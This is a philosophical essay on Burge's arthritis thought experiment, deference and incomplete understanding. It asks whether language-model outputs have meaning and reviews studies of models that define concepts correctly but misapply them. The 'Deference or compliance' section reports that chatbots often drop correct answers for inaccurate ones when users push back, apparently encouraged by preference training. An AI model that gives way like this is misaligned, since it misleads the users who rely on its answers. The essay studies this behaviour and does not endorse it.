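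The patient seems to have a definite belief about his thigh, even though he misunderstands "arthritis". *Interpretative Modesty* describes the reasoning for denying this, which is that when a speaker is confused about a word, nothing in him plays the role that the belief in question would play. A person who believed that he had an inflammation of the joints in his thigh would presumably notice the absurdity, and the patient doesn't. But he uses the same notion when he says that he has had arthritis for years, and his doctor accepts this as a true report. If the mistake made his belief about his thigh indefinite, it would seem to make this belief indefinite too, along with a great many other ordinary beliefs if incomplete understanding is as common as Burge thinks. Some speakers do understand a word too little to believe anything by means of it, but the patient understands "arthritis" well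 enough to discuss his treatment.

McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, accepts the sentence "He believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" but reads it *de re*, which means that it only identifies what the belief is about. On a *de dicto* reading, the words also give the believer's way of thinking about it. If Ana sees the mayor in a doorway and takes him for a lost tourist, we can say *de re* that she believes the mayor is lost, although she isn't thinking of him as the mayor. Similarly, McKinsey takes the report about the patient to mean that he believes, of arthritis, that he has it in his thigh. The patient can think of arthritis as whatever doctors mean by "arthritis". His counterpart would pick out tharthritis in that way, so the same report about the counterpart is false.

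McKinsey supports this with a case in which no community could supply the concept. A researcher discovers arthritis before his language has a word for it. His friend Oscar hears about the work and says he must have the condition in his own thigh. We could truly say that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh, even though no word in his community means arthritis. Oscar is thinking of the disease as the one his friend studies. McKinsey thinks his reading covers both this case and the original, whereas Burge's covers only the original.

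Burge had considered and rejected this reading, because he thought "arthritis" in the report also gives the patient's point of view. He makes a similar point about "water" in *Other Bodies* (1982). He argues that even if a report relates someone to water, it also specifies how that person thinks of it, since replacing "water" with another expression for the same liquid may make the report false. McKinsey replies that whether "arthritis" works this way is the very point they disagree about.

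Substitution does not settle the dispute. "He believes that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh" sounds false. Since "arthritis" means inflammation of the joints, McKinsey infers that the original report can't describe how the patient thinks of his ailment. But Burge held that someone can coherently doubt whether two synonymous expressions mean the same. Burge can therefore say that the patient thinks of his ailment as arthritis without thinking of it as an inflammation of the joints. McKinsey's reading is simpler and explains the case of Oscar better. But it implies that whenever people incompletely understand a word, reports that use it to describe their beliefs specify only what those beliefs are about, not how they think about it.

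McKinsey is also right that many philosophers have concluded too much from the arthritis case. Arthur fully understands what arthritis is, and his belief that it is painful does not depend on how anyone else uses a word. The case therefore shows at most that a community's usage affects the content of beliefs involving concepts the believer does not fully understand.

### Disputing a definition

Sawyer discusses an objection in which Åsa Maria Wikforss grants that the patient has the ordinary concept of arthritis. Burge accepts that even the best speakers can be wrong when they say what something is. Wikforss argues that "arthritis affects only joints" might then be a false theory, which the patient might reject without misunderstanding anything. The two communities might have different theories of one disease. The imagined community might even be our own in the future, after doctors discover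 that arthritis also affects ligaments. The patient and his counterpart would then have the same concept, and the third premise would be false.

Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that the patient's community correctly restricts the word "arthritis" to joints. People who knew the patient might be unable to tell whether he had misunderstood the word or their doctors had a false theory, but the two situations would still be different. Real people also misunderstand words. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas", for example, probably has an incomplete grasp of what a sofa is. The reply saves the thought experiment, but Wikforss's point still matters to anyone interpreting a real speaker, because someone who contradicts a dictionary may not know the definition, or may know it and think it is wrong.

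In 1986 Burge described someone who knows the definition of "sofa" and disputes it. As Sawyer explains the case, a competent English speaker can reliably recognize sofas and knows that people regard them as furniture for sitting on. He comes to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects, and he proposes sensible tests, which show that he is wrong. His physically identical counterpart lives in a place without sofas, where the things that look like sofas are works of art or religious objects, and most would collapse if anyone sat on them. People there know this, but the counterpart has assumed that they take the objects for furniture. When he begins to doubt that the objects are furniture, his doubt is correct, and his only mistake is about what other people think.

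Burge again holds that the two men have different beliefs. The man in our world has a false belief about sofas, and his counterpart has a true belief about something else, which Sawyer calls "safos". Neither has misunderstood a word, so Wikforss's objection does not apply. But the objects also differ, so this is less clearly a case of social influence. Burge concluded that social practice is often not the final authority on what people think, because the agreement behind a definition can be mistaken.

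The man in our world also differs from the patient in that he knows the standard use of "sofa". He departs from it only in his theory, so he can count as one of Kripke's normal speakers. When he sincerely says "Sofas are not made for sitting on", we should take him to believe just that, however strange the belief is.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that few philosophers in the early twenty-first century denied Burge's general view. Philosophers still disagree about the arguments for it. Dierig (2025) argues in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* that Burge's version of the Twin Earth argument fails, though he thinks the same thought experiment can support a better one. Researchers have also found that people's intuitions about such thought experiments differ, which is a problem for arguments that rely heavily on those intuitions.

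### Two communities and one set of weights

No two people have ever had physically identical lives. Identical language models are easier to imagine, because a model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) are numbers in a file. Two training runs with the same text, settings and random choices could in principle produce the same numbers.

Suppose developers train a model on text that often mentions arthritis in fingers, wrists and ankles. The text includes no dictionary or medical textbook, and nothing in it settles whether arthritis can occur in a thigh. Doctors and dictionaries use the word only for joint conditions. A user asks whether someone can have arthritis in the thigh, and the model outputs "Arthritis can occur in the thigh."

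Now suppose the members of another community have written exactly the same training text, and developers there use it to train a model with the same weights. But in dictionaries, clinics and conversations outside that text, people in this community also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments. When a user asks the same question, the model outputs the same sentence.

An externalist who accepts that models' words have meaning must say the two sentences differ in meaning. The people who wrote the training text in the first community were writing about arthritis, and those in the second about tharthritis. If the models' words inherit their meaning from that writing, the sentence is false in the first community and true in the second. Photocopies of identical pages from the two communities would differ in meaning in the same way.

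Burge's argument about belief needs more. Applied to models, it would run as follows:

1. The model in the joints-only community believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh, although it incompletely understands "arthritis".
2. A model with the same weights, training text and outputs could exist in the community that uses the word more widely.
3. That model would not believe that arthritis can occur in the thigh.
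4. So what a model believes depends partly on its community, and not only on its weights, training text and outputs.

An externalist who thinks that models have beliefs, and that a model can understand a word incompletely, as the patient does, must accept that the two models have different beliefs even though their weights are identical.

A sceptic about model beliefs would reject the first premise. She can accept the second as a claim about engineering, and she automatically accepts the third because she thinks neither model believes anything. The argument therefore can't persuade her that models have beliefs, but she can still accept that the two sentences differ in meaning.

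Someone who accepts Bach's objection would also reject the first premise, but for a different reason from the sceptic's. They could grant that the models have beliefs and say that both have the same one, which fits the inferences both models make. Evidence that models have beliefs would therefore count against the sceptic's view but not against Bach's objection.

Davidson's view provides another reason for doubt. He rejects Burge's claim about communal usage, but he thinks that past dealings with the world help determine what people mean and think. In his Swampman example, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him that talks as he does. Davidson denies that the copy means or thinks anything, because it didn't learn its words in contact with the things they name. He allows that people can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, provided that thought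 and language as a whole rest on direct connections with things. A model trained only on text has no such connections of its own, so on his view it may have no thoughts about arthritis, although he accepts that an artificial object could think once it had acquired a suitable causal history.

The patient's response to his doctor supported the claim that he had a belief about arthritis. A chatbot's response to correction is weaker evidence of belief. If a user objects that arthritis affects only joints, the model may apologize and withdraw its claim, but it might do the same if the user were wrong. Its weights also stay the same during the conversation, so it may repeat the mistake to the next user, whereas the patient leaves the clinic no longer thinking he has arthritis in his thigh. We would need separate evidence to show whether a model relies on other speakers to settle what its words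 mean, as the patient seems to.

A more realistic version of the case arises when usage changes after a model's training text ends. McKinsey imagines that he goes to bed with a full understanding of arthritis while a society of rheumatologists votes to apply the word to any rheumatoid ailment. Everyone else hears the news that night and adopts the new usage. He finds it absurd that he would wake up without his old concept. McKinsey used this example against Burge's claim that the arthritis case also works in reverse, where a patient understands the word correctly in our community but too narrowly in the other.

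A model that received no later text would be in the sleeper's position. If it output "Arthritis affects only joints" the next morning, readers who followed the new usage would call the sentence false. An externalist doesn't have to say that the model's belief changed overnight, since Burge thinks the contents of people's thoughts usually change only gradually after they move to a new environment. If the training text alone determines what the model's words mean, its belief will never change unless developers train it again. If the way its users use the words also matters, the belief could change without any change to the model's weights. On the morning after the vote, at least, anyone interpreting the model's belief should read "arthritis" in the old sense.

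## Deference and borrowed meaning

The arthritis patient borrows the meaning of a word from people who know it better, and so does Luke when he writes "Peano". Philosophers often call this deference, but they use the term for at least three things. A speaker may intend to use a word as other people use it. She may be willing to change her usage when someone corrects her. Or her use may descend from earlier uses, because she picked the word up from people who already had it. All three are usually true of someone who learns a word in the ordinary way, so the distinction rarely matters for people. It matters for language models because their words descend from human writing, and chatbots often give way when users correct them, but neither fact shows that they intend anything.

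### What Kripke requires and what the patient shows

Kripke requires two things for a borrowed name to keep its reference: the speaker's use must descend from other people's uses, and the speaker must intend to refer to what they referred to. He imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding that it would suit his pet aardvark. His use would descend from other people's uses, but it would not refer to the emperor, because he did not intend to keep the old reference. Kripke does not require that a speaker be willing to accept correction.

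The arthritis patient shows that willingness when he drops his claim about his thigh. His use of the word also comes from his community's, but Burge's argument does not require that he intend to speak as doctors do. Greenberg (2007) observes in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that philosophers who present such cases typically assume only that the person belongs to a community and does not mean to depart from its conventions. At most, they add that he would revise his usage if he noticed that it differed from the community's.

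In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch point out that the word "deference" does not occur in Burge's 1979 paper. They also doubt that deferring to experts could explain what a word means. A leading authority on arthritis may speak only Mandarin, or speak English as a second language and misuse the English word. If we count as experts only the doctors who use "arthritis" correctly, something other than the experts must determine which use is correct.

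Willingness to accept correction can't explain why the patient and his counterpart have different beliefs, either, because the two men have the same dispositions and would react the same way to the same remark from the same doctor. *Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) raises a similar objection about people whose understanding of a word is partial but not mistaken. Burge held that such a person has his community's concept because he is willing to defer to its understanding, while his twin in another community is not. The paper replies that both might defer to the same understanding if someone offered them the same alternatives, and argues that they would then have the same concept. An externalist can answer that only the community each man actually lives in matters, but then the difference comes from the community rather than from his willingness to defer.

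### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. Their first example uses an ambiguous word. Sita sees a sports bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention helped to make "bat" mean the animal, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

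Hattiangadi and Schoubye use "boot" to extend the point from ambiguity within one variety of English to differences between varieties. In Canada a boot is footwear, but in Britain the word can also mean the storage space at the back of a car. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", her intention determines which variety she is speaking. Sounds and marks have no meaning of their own, and countless possible languages could use the same ones differently, so something must connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions. They think intention is necessary for this. It is not sufficient, since Sita can't mean part of a car when she is talking to Canadians who she knows will misunderstand her.

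Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the intentions can be implicit, so this doesn't demand too much of ordinary speakers, who rarely think about conventions. For example, Sita has one concept of the animal and another of the equipment, and she connects both with the word "bat". If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to refer to the animal.

They argue that a model lacks even implicit intentions. Software divides text into tokens and gives each one a number. "Bat" gets the same number whatever it means, and many tokens are fragments with no meaning. The same kind of network can also learn from images or brain scans, so they doubt that a model encodes the fact that it is processing language. Since training teaches it to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has would be about which tokens occur together. A model also samples from tokens that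 need not have any meaning in common, whereas Sita, when she gives directions, chooses among different ways of saying the same thing.

The argument about token numbers is weak, because those numbers are only where processing starts. Each layer of the network recalculates the vector for a token (the list of numbers that represents it) using the text that came before. "Bat" therefore gets a different vector after a passage about caves than after one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that this difference reflects only which words occur near each other. But the way software numbers tokens does not settle whether such vectors ever amount to concepts.

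### Weak deference and ersatz meaning

An externalist might say that a model doesn't need intentions of its own because it can borrow meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye find this view in Mandelkern and Linzen and call it "weak deference". Without requiring any intention, it holds that someone's use of a word has its conventional meaning if they acquired the word by interacting with a community that has a history of using it that way.

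Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject it partly for Kripke's reason, since the aardvark's owner also acquired "Napoleon" from a community that used it for the emperor. They add that externalism never made intentions unnecessary, and that a speaker can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggested that if any intention is needed, it might just be a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that this might establish that Sita is speaking English, but not which kind of bat she means.

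The stronger form of deference that Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept requires an implicit intention. In their version of the Peano case, Lucy acquires a concept of Peano by reading the name on a web page. The concept becomes part of her beliefs, and she uses the name to express them. She thereby defers to the page's author, even if she has no explicit beliefs about that person. If she later called an aardvark "Peano", explaining the new use would require a second concept. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have such concepts.

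They do allow a speaker to borrow a meaning that she can't identify. Suppose Sita overhears the sentence about the bat, doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." The original speaker's intention determines what Sita has reported. Such cases may be rare among people, but they look more like what a model does when it paraphrases a source. But Sita means to pass on what the other speaker said, while a new sentence from a model may have no single earlier speaker whose intention could determine its meaning.

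If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly. They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. But a reader who takes it to mean the animal gets a relevant answer and learns something true, while taking it to mean a baseball bat makes the sentence obviously false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a photocopied book is different because the copier preserves meanings that an author intended.

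Lederman and Mahowald argued that a model's new sentences can inherit meaning because training preserves intelligibility. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model trained on a language with English grammar but very different word meanings would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that the outputs are not sensitive to intelligibility. But their example changes only what the text means. Speakers of the other language would still find both the training text and the outputs intelligible, so the example does not show that a model trained on gibberish would produce intelligible text.

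### Replies from externalists

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that "Malik is quite tall" has no definite meaning unless a speaker intends some comparison, such as with other five-year-olds. But they set aside cases where a model's output relies on an earlier prompt. This concession helps their opponents, because much of what chatbots produce is a response to prompts. If a British user asks whether a pushchair will fit in the boot of her car, her intention settles what "boot" means, and the answer could take its meaning from her question. This does not explain the meaning of words in the answer that she never used.

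Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, accept that there are good reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, but argue that their words can have meaning without them. They imagine a doctor who wants Mary to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points at what he thinks is Mary's room and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can rightly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the public meaning of his words differed from what he had in mind.

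This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a speaker's words mean whatever she intends them to mean. It works less well against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the doctor did intend to speak English and to say something about a patient. A speaker's intention may determine which language she is speaking and which of two words spelled "bat" she is using, while her surroundings help to determine whom the word "she" refers to. The case shows that what words mean can differ from what the speaker intends, but it doesn't show that words could have meaning if nobody intended anything.

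Cappelen and Deutsch deny that a speaker must intend to preserve a name's reference. In their example, a neighbour with a newborn tells Alfred that the baby, Alpha, often wakes at night. Alfred is an anarchist who has read Kripke and has trained himself never to intend to use a name as others do. When he says, "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much," he is still plainly talking about the baby. They add that even if an intention to rename something can break a chain of reference, as when someone names a pet aardvark "Napoleon", it doesn't follow that continuing the chain requires an intention. On this view, a model could use "Napoleon" to refer to the emperor as long as nothing redirected the name.

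Alfred is a convincing counterexample to Kripke's requirement if it demands an intention that a speaker can notice and refuse to form. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit intentions. Alfred acquired a concept of the baby from his neighbour, and thoughts containing it lead him to complain, so by their standard he defers, whatever he says about it. Their dispute with Cappelen and Deutsch therefore depends on whether a speaker must have a concept each time they use a word, or whether the word needs only an unbroken history. Alfred's case can't settle this, because it includes both.

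### Belonging to a linguistic community

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* challenges a different premise of Mandelkern and Linzen's externalist reply, arguing that models do not belong to any community of speakers.

The paper starts from the idea that members of a linguistic community can speak cooperatively with one another. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. If you show me this respect in a joint activity, I owe you the same, because otherwise I benefit from your effort without doing my share. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes an explanation or an apology, but a user who closes a chatbot's window mid-reply owes it nothing. The paper infers that chatbots do not have discursive respect for us, so they can't speak cooperatively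 and are not members of our linguistic community. It contrasts them with Burge's patient, who does not fully understand "arthritis" but can have thoughts about arthritis because he belongs to the community.

The paper gives a reason to doubt this conclusion. It says that some very young children can't speak cooperatively in this sense, and that adults manage conversations with them without expecting equal treatment in return. But a two-year-old who says "Grandma" refers to her grandmother, and most people would count her as a beginning member of her linguistic community. So either membership doesn't require the ability to cooperate, or a speaker can borrow a word's reference without being a member. The paper has better grounds for saying that models are not full participants who owe and are owed consideration.

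Models influence how the community speaks. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite estimates that people used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. They also cite a study which found that words typical of these models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared. But they do not credit models with authority over usage. In their account, a model's phrasing can become a norm only when people and institutions adopt it. Changing how a community uses words is not enough to make something a speaker, since a spelling checker can do that too.

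### Deference or compliance

A chatbot may accept a correction because the objection indicates how the community uses the word, which is deference, or merely because someone has objected, which is compliance. Stone and Stojnić cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that chatbots often replaced correct answers with inaccurate information when users challenged them. Training on human preferences encourages this, because raters often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user. If a chatbot often gives up correct answers when challenged, its acceptance of a true correction is no evidence of deference.

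Giving a model true and false corrections, stated with equal confidence, would not settle whether it defers to others about what a word means. A model that accepts "Arthritis affects only muscles" as readily as "Arthritis affects only joints" is complying, but someone who defers might also accept both. The patient took his doctor's word for the definition, and he might well have accepted a false one in the same way. Rejecting the false correction would not show deference either, because a model that already knows what "arthritis" means can reject it without relying on anyone.

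A better test would use a word that the model only partly understands. Researchers could invent a technical term, show the model a few examples of its use by people in a fictional trade, and wait for it to misapply the term. Then either a master of the trade or a passing customer could correct it, sometimes in the same words. A system that defers should give more weight to the master and not abandon the master's correction just because the customer insists. It should also work out what follows from the correction, as the patient did when he asked what else might be wrong with his thigh.

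Researchers would also have to separate two kinds of reliance that Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish. In epistemic deference, a person trusts what experts say about arthritis, while in semantic deference, she wants her word "arthritis" to refer to whatever experts use it to refer to. A correction that concerns only the word could help separate them. Suppose someone tells a model only that doctors do not apply "arthritis" to anything in the thigh. If the model leaves the word's meaning to doctors, it should withdraw its earlier claim about arthritis in the thigh as false, but if it was using the word in its own sense, it should stand by the claim and reword it.

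A model that passed all these tests would have shown a selective willingness to accept correction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that it had learned how people respond to corrections and had no intention to use the word as other people do. This objection is harder to maintain if implicit intentions are just whatever explains a speaker's linguistic behaviour. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require the explanation to involve concepts, and a test of behaviour can't show directly whether it does.

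### Concepts without mastery or deference

Greenberg argues that philosophers have given deference too large a role in explaining incomplete understanding. People often seem to have thoughts involving concepts they have not mastered, even when they defer to no one. When Isaac Newton developed the calculus, he had many thoughts about the limits of particular series, and they were often correct. But his best attempts to explain the concept of a limit were confused, and he had no expert to defer to because nobody else at the time understood it better.

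Greenberg also considers judges who wrote before most of their profession had encountered economics. It may seem natural to say that the judge in an old opinion thought a precaution was worth taking when its expected utility exceeded its cost, even though the judge probably had not mastered the concept of expected utility and may not have known that anyone used it.

Someone could reply that the judge was only comparing the likely harm with the cost of preventing it, and that "expected utility" is our description of his reasoning. This is plausible for the judge but less so for Newton, whose results about limits are hard to restate without using the concept. Greenberg mainly questions the motive for such replies. He says philosophers reinterpret these cases because they think their theories can explain incomplete understanding only when a person defers, and he argues that the theories can't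 explain it even then.

Many of these theories hold that having a concept consists in having certain dispositions, such as responding to the right things or drawing the right inferences. If you can recognise jazz and I can't, my willingness to accept your corrections doesn't give me your ability. You may be absent when I hear a piece of music, or keep quiet, or make a mistake because you are tired. If a theorist counts deferring as another way of having a concept, then having the concept no longer consists in having the disposition, and the theory gives no reason to exclude other ways, such as Newton's.

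Greenberg tentatively proposes that a thought involves a concept, at least in part, because the thinker is responsible to the standards of that concept. A beginner at chess is subject to the rules even if she often breaks them. Deferring to others can make a person responsible to a standard, and he suggests that the intention Kripke describes can too. There may be many other ways, such as belonging to a community, taking part in an activity or trying to understand a subject. Newton could be responsible to the standards for limits because he was investigating limits.

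If Greenberg is right, a model might have beliefs about arthritis even if it failed every test of deference, and passing those tests would not guarantee that it had any. His argument also gives externalists another reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since an intention may be only one of several things that make a use of a word answerable to a community's standard. But a thing can be held to a standard without having beliefs, as when people expect a clock to show the right time. A slow clock has no false belief about the time. Greenberg's proposal explains which concepts a thinker's thoughts involve, so it helps with models only if they have thoughts.

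If a model does have thoughts, then on this proposal how it otherwise uses a word matters more than how it responds to correction. Greenberg suggests that people are usually subject to a standard only if they have some tendency to meet it. Someone who moves chess pieces at random may not be subject to the rules of chess. Similarly, a model that claims arthritis can occur in the thigh could have a false belief about arthritis if it otherwise uses the word much as doctors do. If it used the word at random, there would be no reason to think the belief was about arthritis.

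## Partial mastery in people and in models

The arthritis patient is wrong about one important feature of arthritis and right about many others. Someone who knew far less could still repeat true sentences about the disease, but if she knew little enough, we would not say that she believed them. Where we draw that line matters for language models, because they can output a correct definition and then make mistakes we would not expect from a person who understood it.

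### Mrs T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stich describes Mrs T, a woman who had worked for his family. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her when she was young. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she did not know whether she herself had died.

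Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all said no. He uses their answer against theories that identify a belief by its potential effects on a person's other mental states and behaviour. Suppose her illness only erased memories. If she regained them, her surviving memory that McKinley was assassinated would lead her to conclude that he was dead, just as it would have in her youth. Its potential effects are unchanged, so these theories imply that she still has the belief. Stich concludes that whether we credit someone with a belief depends partly on what else she believes at the time.

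The patient has many other beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He draws conclusions from what he says, and he gives up his claim when the doctor corrects him. Mrs T's claim was true and needed no correction, but she had lost almost everything she once knew about assassination and could not even conclude that McKinley was dead. So the patient has a belief even though his sentence is false, while Mrs T apparently lacks the belief that her true sentence would normally express.

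If someone had explained death and assassination to Mrs T, she might have worked out that McKinley was dead, since Stich supposes that she could still reason. But the explanation would have given her the belief back, which doesn't show that she had it all along. Similarly, a model that uses a term correctly after a user defines it may not have understood it before.

Many cases fall between Mrs T and the patient. Stich's eight-year-old son would say that E = mc², but Stich is strongly inclined to think the boy's belief is very different from the one a physicist expresses in the same words. Stich also imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is radically unlike ours. He asked people whether these scientists, if they said that the Hindenburg exploded because it was filled with hydrogen, would believe what we believe. Most felt that the answer was yes and no. Stich warns that such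 intuitions shift with the framing of the question, so they are unlikely to reveal an exact minimum of understanding needed for a belief.

### The limit from critical reasoning

In *Intellect and Concept*, Rattan (2010) discusses Kent Bach's objection that only words can be half understood. Bach says he has no idea what understanding a concept could be, beyond having it and so being able to think with it. One traditional answer is that understanding a concept means knowing its correct analysis. For validity, the analysis might be that an argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. A student might reason well about valid arguments and still doubt this analysis. But she must be thinking about validity to doubt it, so her doubt seems to show that she has the concept. Rattan develops this point as a challenge to the idea of incomplete understanding,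 then defends the idea.

A person can therefore have a concept and be wrong about its definition, but there is a limit to how much she can misunderstand. Burge uses "critical reasoning" for the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts and evaluate them. He argued that this ability limits how far people can be mistaken about what they are thinking. We can construct a similar argument about understanding:

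1. A critical reasoner can often tell whether her thoughts support or contradict one another.
2. She could not do this if she badly misunderstood most of the concepts in those thoughts.
3. So a critical reasoner does not badly misunderstand most of the concepts she thinks with.

The patient shows how reflection can fail for a single concept. His belief about his thigh conflicts with the definition of arthritis, and he could not discover this just by thinking. Rattan describes a similar failure in the student. If the analysis of validity expresses the same concept as the word "valid", she accepts a thought in one form and doubts it in another, without being irrational. People can cope with a few such failures. But if most of a person's concepts were like this, she could not work out by reflection which of her beliefs to give up.

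The argument only limits how badly someone can misunderstand her concepts as a whole, so she could still misunderstand any one of them. The patient can be wrong about arthritis because he understands pain, thighs and doctors well enough to reason about his condition. The argument's second premise suggests that Mrs T's sentence about McKinley seems empty because she could not tell whether "McKinley is alive" contradicted it. But the argument does not settle her case, because she may have understood most of her other concepts.

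Applying the argument to a language model would require evidence that the model evaluates its own thoughts. Researchers have tested something close to this by asking models to judge their own examples of a concept.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) takes the term "potemkin" from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. The paper starts with the question of why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. People tend to misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that catch all the usual misunderstandings.

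Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function, *f*, that labels every relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. They assume one correct interpretation, *f\**. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on the set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but its interpretation differs from *f\** elsewhere. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the concepts it tests.

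"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme; nine came from game theory, such as zero-sum games; and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The paper treated a correct definition as the keystone and then set three tasks. In classification, a model had to say whether an example fit the concept. In generation, it had to produce an example that met extra conditions, such as a haiku about friendship that includes a particular word. In editing, it had to change an example so that it fit the concept or no longer did.

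The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong, along with 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the edits. The paper reports the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at generation, with 23 per cent wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62 per cent.

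Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models applied each concept consistently. They asked a model to write an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether that text was an instance. Across nine models, the two answers conflicted about 11 per cent of the time. The figure was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and about 2 per cent for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering.

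### Objections to the potemkin experiments

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people for comparison. Students often memorise a definition for an exam without being able to use it. The post also criticises the doubling of error rates for making them look worse, but it mistakenly halves the generation and editing rates, which the paper had not doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

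Without results from people, the experiments can't show that potemkin understanding is unique to machines. This limitation matters less for attributing beliefs, because we would also hesitate to say that a student believes the definition of a zero-sum game if she can recite it but can't recognise such a game.

The assumption of a single correct interpretation is reasonable for haiku but doubtful for many other concepts. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models propose counterexamples to definitions of ordinary concepts, such as friend and game. Five human raters with training in philosophy or linguistics accepted an average of 32 per cent of a sample of 60, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. But any two raters gave the same verdict on only 57 to 78 per cent of the items. For example, four of the five denied that make-believe play without rules is a game,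 while the model counted it as one. Some of the potemkin errors may be disagreements of this kind, especially in the psychology tasks, where models had to find biases in posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting" and a majority vote of three psychologists decided the correct answers.

Rhymes and syllables raise a different problem, because a model trained on text has never heard either. Stich points out that we normally ignore differences in perception when we compare beliefs. If a trustworthy person tells two people, one of them colour-blind, that there is a figure 8 on a hidden sheet, they form the same belief, even if only one of them could see the figure if shown the sheet. A model might likewise have beliefs about rhyme even if it is bad at detecting it. Never having heard language can't explain the errors in game theory, which does not depend on sound.

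### Tests on newer models

The models in the 2025 experiments are now old. Several 2026 studies tested newer models, but on different tasks, so their figures can't be used to measure how much the original error rates have changed. The closest study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, June 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. When the models judged their own examples, their consistency averaged 0.89 for valid examples and 0.67 for deliberately invalid ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean of these scores is 0.78, the same as the 2025 consistency result when converted to this scale. The newer models therefore show no clear improvement, although the concepts were different.

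*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* reports a failure much like the potemkin errors.

In the 15 trials that this 2026 paper describes, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to reason about an imaginary world with its own physical law, and none passed a single trial. Typically, a model named the law correctly and then calculated a number using ordinary physics. But newer models can follow simpler stipulations. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, November 2026) reported that GPT-6-astra followed a new meaning stated in the prompt on 99.8 per cent of 1,244 items.

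Newer models are also less reliable about definitions than the 94.2 per cent figure suggests. In a July study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected 63 per cent of the altered ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted only 33.2 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 96.1 per cent of the altered ones. In a sample of GPT-5.2's wrong rejections, 62 per cent gave accurate criticism but applied too strict a standard, so many of its errors resemble excessive strictness more than a lack of knowledge.

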